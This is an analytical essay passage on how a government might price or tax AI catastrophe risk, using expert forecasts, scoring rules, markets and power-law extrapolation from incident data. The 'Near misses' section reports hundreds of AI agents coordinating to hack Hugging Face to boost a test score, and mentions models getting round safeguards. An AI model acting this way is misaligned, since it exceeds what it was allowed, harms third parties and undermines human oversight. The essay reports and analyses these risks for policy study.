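The forecasts for slow and rapid progress come closest to what is needed to set a tax. "Slow" describes a world in which AI is a capable assistant by 2030, and "rapid" one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The forecast risk by 2050 is 4 percentage points higher in the rapid world than in the slow one, a difference of at least 32 million expected deaths. The experts' written reasons suggest they thought faster progress would itself raise the risk, since even the optimists agreed that it leaves society less time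 to adapt. But a tax authority would still have to work out how much of the move from slow to rapid progress a given amount of computing accounts for, which the survey didn't cover.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report probabilities that look far more alarming. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part, and 214 completed all three rounds. On average, the experts thought 18 of 24 kinds of risk each had more than a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. The highest probability was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities.

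The Delphi study's definition of "catastrophic" explains much of the difference. It covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. LEAP's definition of a global catastrophe requires at least 800 times as many deaths. The Delphi thresholds also don't match each other. At $10 million per death, a million deaths come to $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. A 21.5% chance could therefore mean an expected loss of about $20 billion or about $2 trillion, depending on which threshold an expert was thinking of. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent.

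The 18 probabilities can't simply be combined either. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%.

Saeri and colleagues warn against this reading because the outcomes are probably correlated. For instance, an AI that helps someone build a weapon could count under two headings.

The study did ask how far precautions would help, which Jones had to assume. With "pragmatic" mitigations, the estimated chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell to 12%, a reduction of a little under half. That is close to Jones's baseline assumption about how much of the risk money could remove, though for a much smaller disaster. But the researchers deliberately left the mitigations vague because they worried that naming a figure, such as a share of GDP, would influence the answers. Nobody can therefore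 calculate how much risk each dollar would remove.

### Why discussion didn't produce agreement

The tournament's organisers hoped that experts and superforecasters would learn from each other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views. Participants who were better at predicting what others would say tended to give lower probabilities of disaster, but such predictions test how well they understood people.

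In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls, in which the typical sceptic spent 80 hours and the typical worried participant 31. Participants estimated the probability of an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

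Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so they disagreed mainly because they had different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, as happened to large mammals on most continents. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The worried group put the chance that AI would have some severe effect on humanity in that time at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%.

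With views this far apart, the method of pooling matters a great deal. Taking each group's median as its forecast, the ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. The geometric mean, which forecasters sometimes prefer for small probabilities because it averages orders of magnitude, is

√(20% × 0.12%) ≈ 1.5%.

The median of the whole group is even more sensitive to who takes part. If every sceptic's forecast is lower than every worried participant's, adding one sceptic to the 22 moves the median to the highest sceptical forecast, while adding one worried participant moves it to the lowest worried forecast. No formula for combining the forecasts can show which group is right.

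*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, suggests reporting two numbers instead of a single percentage. If one side of a die has a star, two sides are blank and nobody has seen the other three, the chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 (called the belief) and at most 4/6 (the plausibility). This describes ignorance about AI more honestly, but an official setting a tax would still have to choose a rate somewhere between those the two numbers imply.

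The wording of a question can also change the answer. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% in one version and 1 in 15 million in another, which used odds instead of percentages and gave different examples. An employee of the institute, commenting on its announcement of the tournament, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected the effect to be smaller among experts and superforecasters, which seems likely, but even a much smaller effect could matter.

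### Scoring forecasts of rare events

A good track record might show which forecasters to believe. For ordinary events, organisers can measure a forecaster's record with a scoring rule. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, which is also the formula for a language model's loss.

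Neither score does much to identify forecasters who exaggerate rare dangers. If an event has a one-in-a-million chance and a forecaster says 1%, the event almost certainly won't happen, and the forecaster's logarithmic penalty will be about 0.01. A forecaster who gives 60% to an event whose true probability is 70% scores about 0.02 worse, on average, than if they had said 70%. A small error about an everyday event is therefore penalised about twice as much as being wrong by a factor of 10,000 about a disaster.

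Narayanan and Kapoor turn this into a thought experiment. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event, and those probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability. The other does too, except that they report 1% whenever the true probability is lower. The question is how many forecasts it would take to be 95% sure that the first forecaster scores better.

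Call the lower limit ε, here 0.01. The two forecasters differ only on the fraction ε of events with a true probability below it, and on those events the average gap in their logarithmic scores is also roughly ε. Over all events, the gap is therefore about ε², or 0.0001. Luck makes individual scores vary by far more than that. The number of forecasts needed to find so small a gap grows as 1 divided by its square:

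1 / (ε²)² = 1 / ε⁴ = 100 million.

With the Brier score, the average gap is about ε³, and the answer is around a trillion.

They conclude that nobody can detect a systematic exaggeration of such risks from the data. That goes too far, because their forecasters mostly forecast events that aren't rare, and organisers could ask only about very unlikely ones. If a forecaster rightly gave 1% to each of 300 independent events, the chance that none would happen is only about 5%, so seeing none would suggest exaggeration. A test like this is practical, and the institute's employee said in the same discussion that a project on low probabilities was under way. The test could expose people who exaggerate the chance of rare events in general, but someone might pass it and still be wrong about AI.

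Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring rules push forecasts upwards. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to aim high. Someone who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 2% gets the best expected score by reporting about 1%. But 1% is also the right figure for setting a price, because the expected loss depends on the average of the possible risks. If the forecaster reported a lower "typical" value, officials would set the price too low.

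For distant events, the tournament instead rewarded people for predicting each other's forecasts, on the theory that anyone trying to do so would think hard about the truth. Now that the medians are public, participants in a future tournament could repeat them with minor changes. The forecasts might then converge without anyone learning anything about AI.

### What the track records show

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall, and that both had done much better than educated members of the public. So there is some skill to pool. But both groups had underestimated AI progress, and the institute's summary of the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, adds that superforecasters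 had underestimated it the most.

Forecasters have underestimated AI progress in other cases too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. AI's score on a test of competition mathematics was at the extreme high end of what forecasters had thought possible. By the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

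Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months and again found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI solution to one such problem in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

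Some forecasts have been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more. On a fifth, a cybersecurity test, it was too low by 20 percentage points. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment so far. They have been worse at predicting what AI can do than how soon it changes the economy, and a catastrophe depends on both.

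If LEAP's experts have made the same mistake, their overall forecast is too low by their own reasoning, because they think rapid progress raises the risk by 2050 from 1% to 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments about who becomes a forecaster imply that the forecast is too high, but nobody can measure either bias well enough to calculate the net effect.

Short-term results also don't reveal which side is right about the long term. In the 2023 follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The groups expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them. Climate scientists who disagree about equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) can expect the next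 few decades of temperature records to narrow their disagreement more than that.

AI forecasters have made pooled judgement faster and cheaper. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters on its benchmark. One system, from the company Cassi AI, scored above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. This result is impressive because these questions often need judgement about one-off events rather than a search through old data.

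Good Judgment, the company that recruits superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute had to estimate how people would do on newer questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters were still ahead of individual AI systems on the forecasting site Metaculus. The dispute matters little for pricing a catastrophe. AI systems that forecast ordinary events as well as the best humans could update thousands of forecasts a week, but as with AIRO, a good record on such events is weak evidence of skill at forecasting catastrophes.

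### Why markets can't settle the question

A market price is also pooled judgement, but people lose money when they are wrong. It is hard to beat. On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters see the current market price before they answer, yet *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the forecasters with enough results to test had scored worse than that price, and none had clearly beaten it. If investors could bet on an AI catastrophe, officials might reasonably prefer the market's number to any panel's.

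No such bet is possible for extinction. A contract that pays $100 if humanity dies out would sell for close to zero whether the risk was 0.01% or 50%, because nobody would be left to pay or be paid. A contract that pays $100 in 2100 if humanity survives doesn't help either. It pays out in the same circumstances as an ordinary safe bond, so the two should cost the same however likely extinction is.

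People who disagree can try to get round this by paying in advance. The sceptic gives the worried person $100 now, and the worried person repays it with interest if the world still exists in 2100. For the bet to be fair, the repayment must be multiplied by 1 / (1 − p), where p is the probability of extinction. Before interest, the fair repayment is about $103 for someone who believes the AI experts' 3% and $100.40 for someone who believes the superforecasters' 0.38%. Spread over more than 70 years, the difference is less than 0.04 percentage points of interest a year. The chance that the borrower or their heirs won't pay would matter far more.

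Interest rates might still contain some information, because people who expect to die soon have less reason to save. In Ramsey's formula, r = ρ + ηg, a yearly chance of extinction adds roughly that amount to ρ. A 10% chance within a decade would add about one percentage point to interest rates, which investors would notice. The AI experts' 1.1% by 2050 would add only about 0.04 points. Rapid growth from AI would also raise rates, because g is the growth rate. If η is 1, three extra points of growth add three points to the interest rate. An investor who sees rates rise therefore can't tell whether other investors expect faster growth or extinction.

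A global catastrophe that leaves most people alive is easier to bet on in principle, since survivors could collect. But suppose a contract pays $1 if one happens by 2050, and traders agree that the chance is 2%. Someone who sells it for 2 cents has to set aside the other 98 cents for 24 years to guarantee the payment. At 2% interest, those 98 cents would grow to about $1.58 in a bond. If the market pays no interest on deposits, hardly anyone will sell at 2 cents, and the price will be too high to use as a probability.

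Insurance premiums can understate the risk of a catastrophe because an insurer can lose only the money it has. If a company with $10 billion faces a 1% chance of a $1 trillion claim, the expected claim is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $100 million, because it would go bankrupt and leave the rest unpaid. A premium based on its own loss would be a hundred times too low. Premiums are a better guide to the risk of AI accidents that insurers could afford to pay for, such as a chatbot's bad advice or a hospital system that fails for a day.

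## Whether small AI harms can tell us about catastrophes

Insurers can price AI accidents that happen often enough to leave records. If they could also estimate from the frequency of those accidents how often far larger ones will happen, there would be a basis for pricing catastrophe. This is the first point on which the optimists and the critics disagree. Harford, despite his doubts about p(doom), writes that smaller losses "might well tell us something about larger risks". Narayanan and Kapoor accept that extrapolating from small events to large ones works for asteroids but argue that it doesn't work for AI.

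### How astronomers estimate the risk from asteroids

Nobody has watched an asteroid large enough to threaten civilisation hit the Earth, but small ones explode in the atmosphere every year. US government sensors had recorded 748 bright fireballs by July 2018. *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018) found that their energies follow a power law, in which the number of events of at least size s is

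N(s) = A × s^(−α).

The tail exponent α describes how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. For the fireballs, α is about 1, with a large margin of error, so impacts with ten times the energy are about ten times as rare. If α were 0.5, they would be only about three times as rare. The pattern holds over a thousandfold range of energy, and astronomers can extend it to impacts larger than any they have recorded.

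A version for diameter, which *Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. II* (2026) uses for comparison, is

impacts per year = 37 / D^2.7,

with D in metres. It gives one impact by an object at least 10 metres across every 13 or 14 years. That fits the satellite records cited in *NEOMOD 2* (2023), which suggest an interval of about 10 years, give or take a factor of two. For asteroids at least a kilometre across, the formula gives one impact every 3.4 million years.

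Astronomers can check that last figure because they can see large asteroids through telescopes before any of them hits. Roughly 1,000 near-Earth asteroids are more than a kilometre across. *The near-Earth asteroid population from two decades of observations* (2016) cites earlier studies that gave each near-Earth asteroid an average chance of about two in a billion per year of hitting the Earth. Multiplying the two gives one impact every 500,000 years, about seven times as often as the formula implies. *How to defuse Earth impact threat announcements* (2010), which describes this kind of calculation, notes that a single power law is only an approximation. In this case, extending the curve from small impacts alone gives a rate within a factor of ten of the telescope-based estimate, and astronomers can use their observations to correct it.

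*Small Near-Earth Asteroids as a Source of Meteorites* (2015) also compares other evidence that overlaps with both: the low-frequency sound of explosions in the air and the flashes that small objects make when they hit the Moon. Physics helps explain differences between the sources. *NEOMOD 2* found that small asteroids hit the Earth more often than expected from their numbers because of the orbits they tend to follow. Astronomers also use physics to work out which impacts to worry about. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that data from nuclear weapons tests help researchers calculate how large an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world.

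Even with this support, small changes in the exponent can greatly change the estimate. In one extrapolation in *Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. II*, changing the exponent for diameter from 2.28 to 2.70 cuts the estimated rate of 10-metre impacts about tenfold.

### What AI incident databases contain

The nearest thing AI has to the fireball records is the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mainly from news reports. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) reports that it held 1,597 records on 27 July 2026. Most describe events far less serious than a catastrophe. A recent entry on the database's home page concerns a former police officer in California who reportedly used licence-plate cameras to track a woman and her partners. The total also depends on what is counted. The OECD's monitor, which includes hazards as well as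 actual incidents, has more than 14,000 entries, according to Globaia.

Fitting a power law requires a size for each event. In MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, a language model reads the reports in the AI Incident Database and rates each incident on 13 kinds of harm, from physical injury to financial loss, at five levels from "negligible" to "catastrophic". The model agrees with human experts about as often as two experts agree with each other. But five levels measure size only coarsely. On a similar scale that MIT FutureTech gave to experts, the top level starts at a million deaths and also includes threats to humanity's existence, so a disaster that killed a million people would get the same rating as one 8,000 times larger. The incident ratings also leave out harms that build up over many events, such as lost jobs.

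Reporting bias is a bigger problem. An incident enters the database only if it attracts publicity, so failures that a company notices and fixes quietly are mostly missing. Chincholikar and Chawla checked whether company reports could fill the gap. For 307 recorded incidents involving 21 companies listed in the United States, they searched each company's regulatory filings for the following year. The filings specifically mentioned only four of the incidents. Severe incidents weren't detectably more likely to appear, though with so few disclosures the test was weak. No US law required companies to report AI incidents during the period.

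AI companies know of far more problematic cases than the public record shows. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which AI models had done something that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as getting round a safeguard. Some happened in tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most aren't known to have caused harm outside the companies. Counting these cases would raise the number of AI incidents more than tenfold.

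The pattern of AI incidents is also changing while the data are being collected. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI systems, compared an index of incidents with an index of use. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew about 4.5-fold each year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. The data are noisy, and the incident index combines very different kinds of harm. Over a similar period the worst cases became more serious, from an airline's chatbot inventing a refund policy in 2022 to families bringing wrongful-death lawsuits by 2025. If harms are becoming rarer per use but larger, the exponent is falling, and a curve fitted to old incidents will underestimate the large ones.

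Not every technology shows this instability. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) divided nuclear incidents from 1957 to 2011 into five periods of 25 events each and found an exponent of about 0.7 for financial losses above $30 million in every period. Safety analysts had predicted that damage would stop growing at some limit, but the recorded losses showed no such limit. People who want to learn about AI catastrophes from small harms can reasonably point to this case, because the pattern of past losses was a better guide than the engineers' models.

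### From 50 deaths to 800 million

In the 2026 LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance of happening by the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. If such events happen independently at a steady rate, a 62% chance of at least one corresponds to an expected number of

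−ln(1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.97.

For illustration, treat the threshold as 50 deaths and ignore the money. (The two are far apart, since $100 billion for 50 deaths is $2 billion each.) The 800 million deaths of a global catastrophe are 16 million times as many. With a power law, the expected number of catastrophes by 2050 is

0.97 × 16,000,000^(−α).

An exponent of 0.5 gives a probability of about 0.02%, and 0.25 gives about 1.5%. To match the 2% that LEAP's experts gave for a catastrophe, the exponent has to be about 0.23. The table also includes the nuclear industry's exponent of 0.7, although that was estimated from dollar figures rather than deaths.

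| AI event by 2050 | Exponent 0.25 | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| At least 1,000 deaths | 37% | 19% | 11% |
| At least 100,000 deaths | 13% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| At least 800 million deaths | 1.5% | 0.02% | 0.0009% |

The starting probability matters much less than the exponent. Replacing the experts' 62% with the public's 35% roughly halves the bottom row, while raising the exponent from 0.25 to 0.5 divides it by 63.

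Researchers would need many disasters to measure the exponent well enough. The standard error of an estimate from n events is about α / √n. Suppose 20 AI disasters had each killed at least 50 people and the best estimate of the exponent was 0.23. The 95% range would be about 0.13 to 0.33, which implies a chance of catastrophe over the forecast period of between 0.4% and 11%. At the rate the experts expect, 20 such disasters would take about 500 years.

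Smaller incidents are more common, but they bring back the problem of reporting bias. Suppose the true exponent is 0.6 and journalists report one in ten incidents that kill one person, all incidents that kill 1,000, and a steadily rising share in between. The reported incidents will then have an exponent of about 0.27. Extending that curve to 800 million deaths will make a catastrophe look about 250 times too likely.

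If a single curve with an exponent of 0.23 ran from the experts' two forecasts down to incidents with one death, there would be only two or three deadly AI incidents of any size by 2050. Trout and colleagues already report a growing number of wrongful-death lawsuits over AI, so the final number will surely be higher, even if courts reject many of them. The experts' forecasts therefore imply a curve that falls steeply among small incidents and then flattens. A fit to small incidents alone would miss the flat part, which contains nearly all the expected deaths.

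Another way to estimate the top of the curve is to count past catastrophes. The Black Death probably killed more than a tenth of humanity within a few years in the fourteenth century, and nothing since has killed so large a share so quickly. One such event in about 700 years implies roughly a 3.5% chance in any 24-year period. That is close to the 4.2% that LEAP's experts gave for a catastrophe from any cause by 2050, a figure the Forecasting Research Institute quotes in its post on AIRO. But an estimate based on a plague is little help in working out AI's share of the risk. No technology has caused a catastrophe on this scale in about 250 years of industry. With 95% confidence, that rules out only yearly rates above about 1.2%, so the chance over 24 years could still be as high as about one in four.

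### Checking forecasts on smaller disasters

People can at least score forecasts of smaller disasters. AIRO, the dashboard on which AI models forecast catastrophes, uses severity thresholds that, according to Harford, range from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of 10% of the world's population. A forecaster who is badly wrong about the lower thresholds loses some credibility on the higher ones.

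Harm can reach each threshold on the ladder through deaths, an equivalent amount of illness, or economic damage, so the thresholds aren't points on a single curve of deaths. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion, which means a cyberattack that cost $220 billion without killing anyone would count the same as 100,000 deaths. Some of the forecasts also cover the total harm from many incidents rather than the harm from the largest one, so researchers can't take an exponent directly from the dashboard.

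Being right about the lower thresholds is also little evidence of being right about the highest one. A forecaster who believes the first column of the table and one who believes the last differ by a factor of about 1,700 on the probability of a global catastrophe, but only by a factor of three on that of an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The first gives a 63% chance that no such event happens by 2050 and the second gives 89%, so its absence would be weak evidence for choosing between them.

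Some disagreements are large enough to test sooner. LEAP's experts thought that if their smaller disaster happens at all, there is a one-in-four chance of it happening by 2031 and an even chance by 2035. Combined with the 62% chance that it happens at all, that makes about 15% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. The Delphi panel of Saeri and colleagues gave 21.5% by late 2030 to a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone, with a far higher threshold for deaths. These forecasts seem to conflict, because a larger disaster from one kind of AI risk should be less likely than a smaller one from any kind, though the panel also counted harms other than deaths, which may explain part of the gap. If nothing near either threshold has happened by 2031, that will count more against the Delphi panel's near-term forecast than against LEAP's, but it won't be much of a test of either panel's forecast for 2100.

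### Why loss of control may not fit the curve

AI harms have much less in common with each other than asteroid impacts do, since small and large asteroids are the same kind of object and hit the Earth for the same reasons. According to MIT's analysis of the AI Incident Database, tools that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents. The share of incidents that people cause deliberately rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Counting faked voices and videos more accurately won't reveal whether developers will lose control of a superintelligent system. Nearly all the incidents also involve systems already in use, whereas a company could lose control of a model before releasing it.

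LEAP's forecasters seem to have had ordinary failures in mind for the smaller disaster. They most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. If catastrophe comes from somewhere else, the expected number of events of at least size s is better written as

A × s^(−α) + q,

where q is the expected number of catastrophes from loss of control. An exponent of 0.7 for everyday harms and a q of 0.02 would fit the experts' forecasts of 62% and 2%, and would also allow for about 15 deadly incidents by 2050. But q contributes only 0.02 of the 0.97 expected events with at least 50 deaths. No statistician could find so small a contribution in the incident data, so the experts could be right about everyday harms and wrong about q by a factor of ten in either direction.

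Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, states the worry mathematically. In some systems, a small change in one quantity produces a sudden jump in behaviour, as when water reaches freezing point. Perrier analyses when such jumps in AI systems lead to heavy-tailed outcomes, and cautions that knowing how a system's parameters vary isn't necessarily enough to know the distribution of catastrophic risk. Even measurements taken just before a jump could look smooth and reassuring.

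The distribution of losses once things had gone wrong is also unknown. *Dark Speculation* (2025) points out that climate scientists can model risk with defined quantities such as temperature and sea level, while AI researchers first have to specify a distribution of losses. Its simplest example is an exponential distribution, where large losses become rare much faster than under a power law. If AI disasters killed 500 people on average and losses were exponential, only about one disaster in 500 million would kill at least 10,000. Under a power law, disasters that large could be fairly common. Even the 748 measured fireball explosions don't fully rule out a distribution other than a power law, and AI researchers have far less data.

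Climate scientists could test their estimates against conditions outside recent experience, such as the ice ages and the warm Pliocene. There is no comparable record for AI, because no earlier society has lived with machines more capable than its people.

### Near misses and warnings

The reply is that loss of control probably has small versions too, even if few reach the incident databases. The case that alarmed people most in 2026 was an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As Mills describes it, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents coordinated through a message board and hacked the company to improve their results on a cybersecurity test. The attack is relevant evidence even without any deaths, because the agents used some of the abilities that a system would need to escape human control.

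*AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports a lecture in which Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, said recent events were roughly what one might expect to see shortly before something really bad. A forecaster also needs to know how likely such events are when nothing very bad follows, because they might be just as common then. Suppose somebody starts with a 2% chance of catastrophe and thinks this year's events had a 60% chance of happening if a catastrophe was coming. If the events had a 20% chance of happening otherwise, the estimate should rise to about 6%. If they had a 50% chance, it should rise only to 2.4%. Researchers don't yet have data on how often near misses happen without a catastrophe following, and the people closest to the Hugging Face attack disagree about its significance. Some at OpenAI consider it a one-off that resulted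 from unusual testing.

Near misses can also make a catastrophe less likely. Some LEAP forecasters expected warning events to lead to protective rules before any disaster could kill 10% of humanity. Trout and colleagues describe how anaesthetists and their insurers began pooling data on malpractice claims in response to the rising premiums of the 1970s. Deaths fell from one in 10,000 patients in that decade to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, and many people credit the project with much of the improvement. A run of small asteroid impacts doesn't change the chance of a large one, but governments and companies may respond to a run of small AI disasters, so more small harms could mean fewer large ones, which is the opposite of what the curve implies.

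### What data would settle the matter

Better reporting would improve estimates of the lower part of the curve. Trout and colleagues want the law to require companies to disclose severe AI incidents. For lesser incidents, they want a confidential database modelled on the scheme that NASA runs for aviation. The EU's AI Act introduces a duty to report serious incidents with high-risk systems. To help set a damage price, the reports would have to quantify deaths and losses and show how much people were using the systems.

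Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, argues against waiting for data. The US government has long required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter wants the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This exercise could produce better estimates of what a particular disaster would cost, but insurers would still need someone to judge how often to expect one.

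A stronger test would be to fit a curve to incidents that kill between one and ten people, use it to predict how many will kill 100 or more, and see whether the prediction holds through several generations of AI models. The nuclear exponent stayed the same for half a century, which satisfies a looser version of this test. If AI's exponent changes with every generation, the curve won't be reliable far beyond the data it was fitted to.

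For loss of control, researchers could count how many safeguards a system gets past. Suppose one attempt in 100 gets past the first safeguard, one in 100 of those gets past the next, and the proportion stays the same as models improve. Researchers could then estimate how often attempts would get past more safeguards with some confidence, as astronomers do with impacts. But if half of the attempts that get past the first safeguard defeat all the others, that pattern would not hold, and the rate of small breaches would be the main concern. Neither result would show how often a system that had defeated every safeguard would kill 800 million people.

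## What a disputed probability does to the credibility of a price

If small harms can't show how likely a catastrophe is, a government that wants to price the risk has to use a probability that informed people dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor think such a price can't justify imposing a burden on anyone, because officials couldn't give a sceptic a reason to accept the probability. Defenders of pooled judgement reply that a government with no number is in effect using zero. Who is right depends partly on how much the price varies across the disputed probabilities, and partly on what the price would be used for.

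### From probability to price

The price is proportional to the disputed probability. At a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million, avoiding a given chance of extinction is worth that chance times $10 million to each person.

| Probability of extinction | Value of avoiding it, per person |
|---|---|
| 0.25% | $25,000 |
| 0.38% | $38,000 |
| 3% | $300,000 |
| 12% | $1.2 million |

The middle two probabilities are the tournament medians for extinction from AI by 2100, from superforecasters and AI experts respectively. The lowest is close to the point where optimal spending falls to zero in Jones's model, and the highest is one that someone who agrees with Hubinger that the risk is above 10% might give. The highest is 48 times the lowest, and the two medians differ by a factor of eight. The 5–95% range for equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS), 2.3 to 4.7°C, spans only a factor of two.

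Comparing the extinction probability with equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) understates the uncertainty in the carbon price, because ECS is only one of several inputs and the price rises more than proportionally with it. If damage rises with the square of warming, doubling ECS roughly quadruples the harm from an extra tonne. The extinction probability enters much nearer the end of its calculation, so it would be fairer to compare it with the social cost of carbon (SCC), for which published estimates differ by a factor of about a hundred.

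The two ranges also measure different things. Sherwood and colleagues weighed all the evidence and gave a range within which one physical quantity probably lies. The table lists best estimates from several people, each of whom might give a wide range. The spread among those estimates could shrink if everyone copied the same forecast, without anybody knowing more about AI.

The largest figure in the table, $1.2 million, is also too high to take literally. It equals about 14 years of output per person in the United States. The VSL is meant for small risks, and few people could pay that much to avoid a large one. None of the four values is a tax rate, because setting one would also require an estimate of how much one more unit of AI activity changes the probability of catastrophe.

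### Which average a price should use

Even a single group's answers can yield very different probabilities, depending on the averaging method. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a philanthropic fund's essay contest, used a survey of 42 people from online communities that discuss AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves at least marginally expert. Respondents gave probabilities for six steps that would all have to happen before an AI escaped control and caused an existential catastrophe. For example, safe systems would have to be much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones, and an AI's power would have to grow until it had disempowered nearly everyone. Multiplying the average answers for the six steps gives 18.7%.

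The essayist thought this figure hid the disagreement at each step, and ran 5,000 simulations to show it. Each simulation picked one person's answer at random for each step and multiplied the six answers. The geometric mean of the resulting risks was about 1.6%. Around half of them were below 3%, and about 5% of them were 50% or more.

Low answers affect a product much more than high ones. Five steps at 60% each multiply to about 8%. Changing one step to 10% cuts the product to 1.3%, but changing one to 100% raises it only to 13%. With six steps and 42 people, many simulations pick at least one low answer, and no later answer can make up for it.

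This is a good description of the spread, but 1.6% is the wrong number for a price. The expected loss is

L × (arithmetic mean of p),

where L is the loss if the catastrophe happens. Suppose there is an even chance that the risk is 0.1% or 20%. With eight billion people, the expected number of deaths is the average of 8 million and 1.6 billion, or 804 million. That matches the arithmetic mean of the two risks, 10.05%. Their geometric mean is 1.4%, which implies only 113 million deaths, so a tax based on it would charge about a seventh of the expected harm.

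The essay's own results also show this. If 5% of worlds have a risk of at least 50%, the arithmetic mean is at least 2.5%, well above 1.6%, even if every other world is perfectly safe. One commenter put the arithmetic mean of the simulations at 9.65%. At a VSL of $10 million, using that average instead of the 1.6% one raises the value of avoiding the risk from $160,000 to $965,000 a person.

The geometric mean is easier to justify when several people estimate the same thing and the task is to decide what a reasonable person should believe after hearing them. The simulations mix this task with averaging over uncertainty, because each simulated world combines answers from different people. A government could use a geometric mean to pool the answers to each step, but it should still take the arithmetic mean over the remaining uncertainty.

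The essayist didn't want anyone to rely on the 1.6% either, and compared using averages to a shop ordering trousers with 1.97 legs because that is the human average. The essayist advised finding out which kind of world we live in, and the most informative question seemed to be whether people could contain a misbehaving AI. That is sensible advice for research funders, but a tax can have only one rate at a time. Until someone answers the question, the arithmetic mean is the average that makes the expected charge equal the expected harm.

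A corrective tax should be based on the average slope, dp/dx. Scenarios where catastrophe is nearly certain, whatever companies do, raise the average probability but add almost nothing to the right tax. The survey included no question about slopes.

Some economists would charge more than the expected harm. *(Private)-Retroactive Carbon Pricing [(P)ReCaP]* (Bengio, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) describes a proposal to add a risk premium to the social cost of carbon, because cutting emissions also makes the worst outcomes less likely. The legal scholar David Weisbach answered that a tax should equal the expected harm and change as new information arrives. Officials who set a carbon tax can wait for such information, but for extinction from AI there may be none until it is too late. This strengthens the case for a premium, though nobody has a method for calculating one from a disputed probability.

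### Accuracy and resistance to manipulation

People who call a price credible may mean that it is close to the true harm, that interested parties can't easily change it, or that it will still be in force after a lawsuit or an election. A price can have any one of these qualities without the others.

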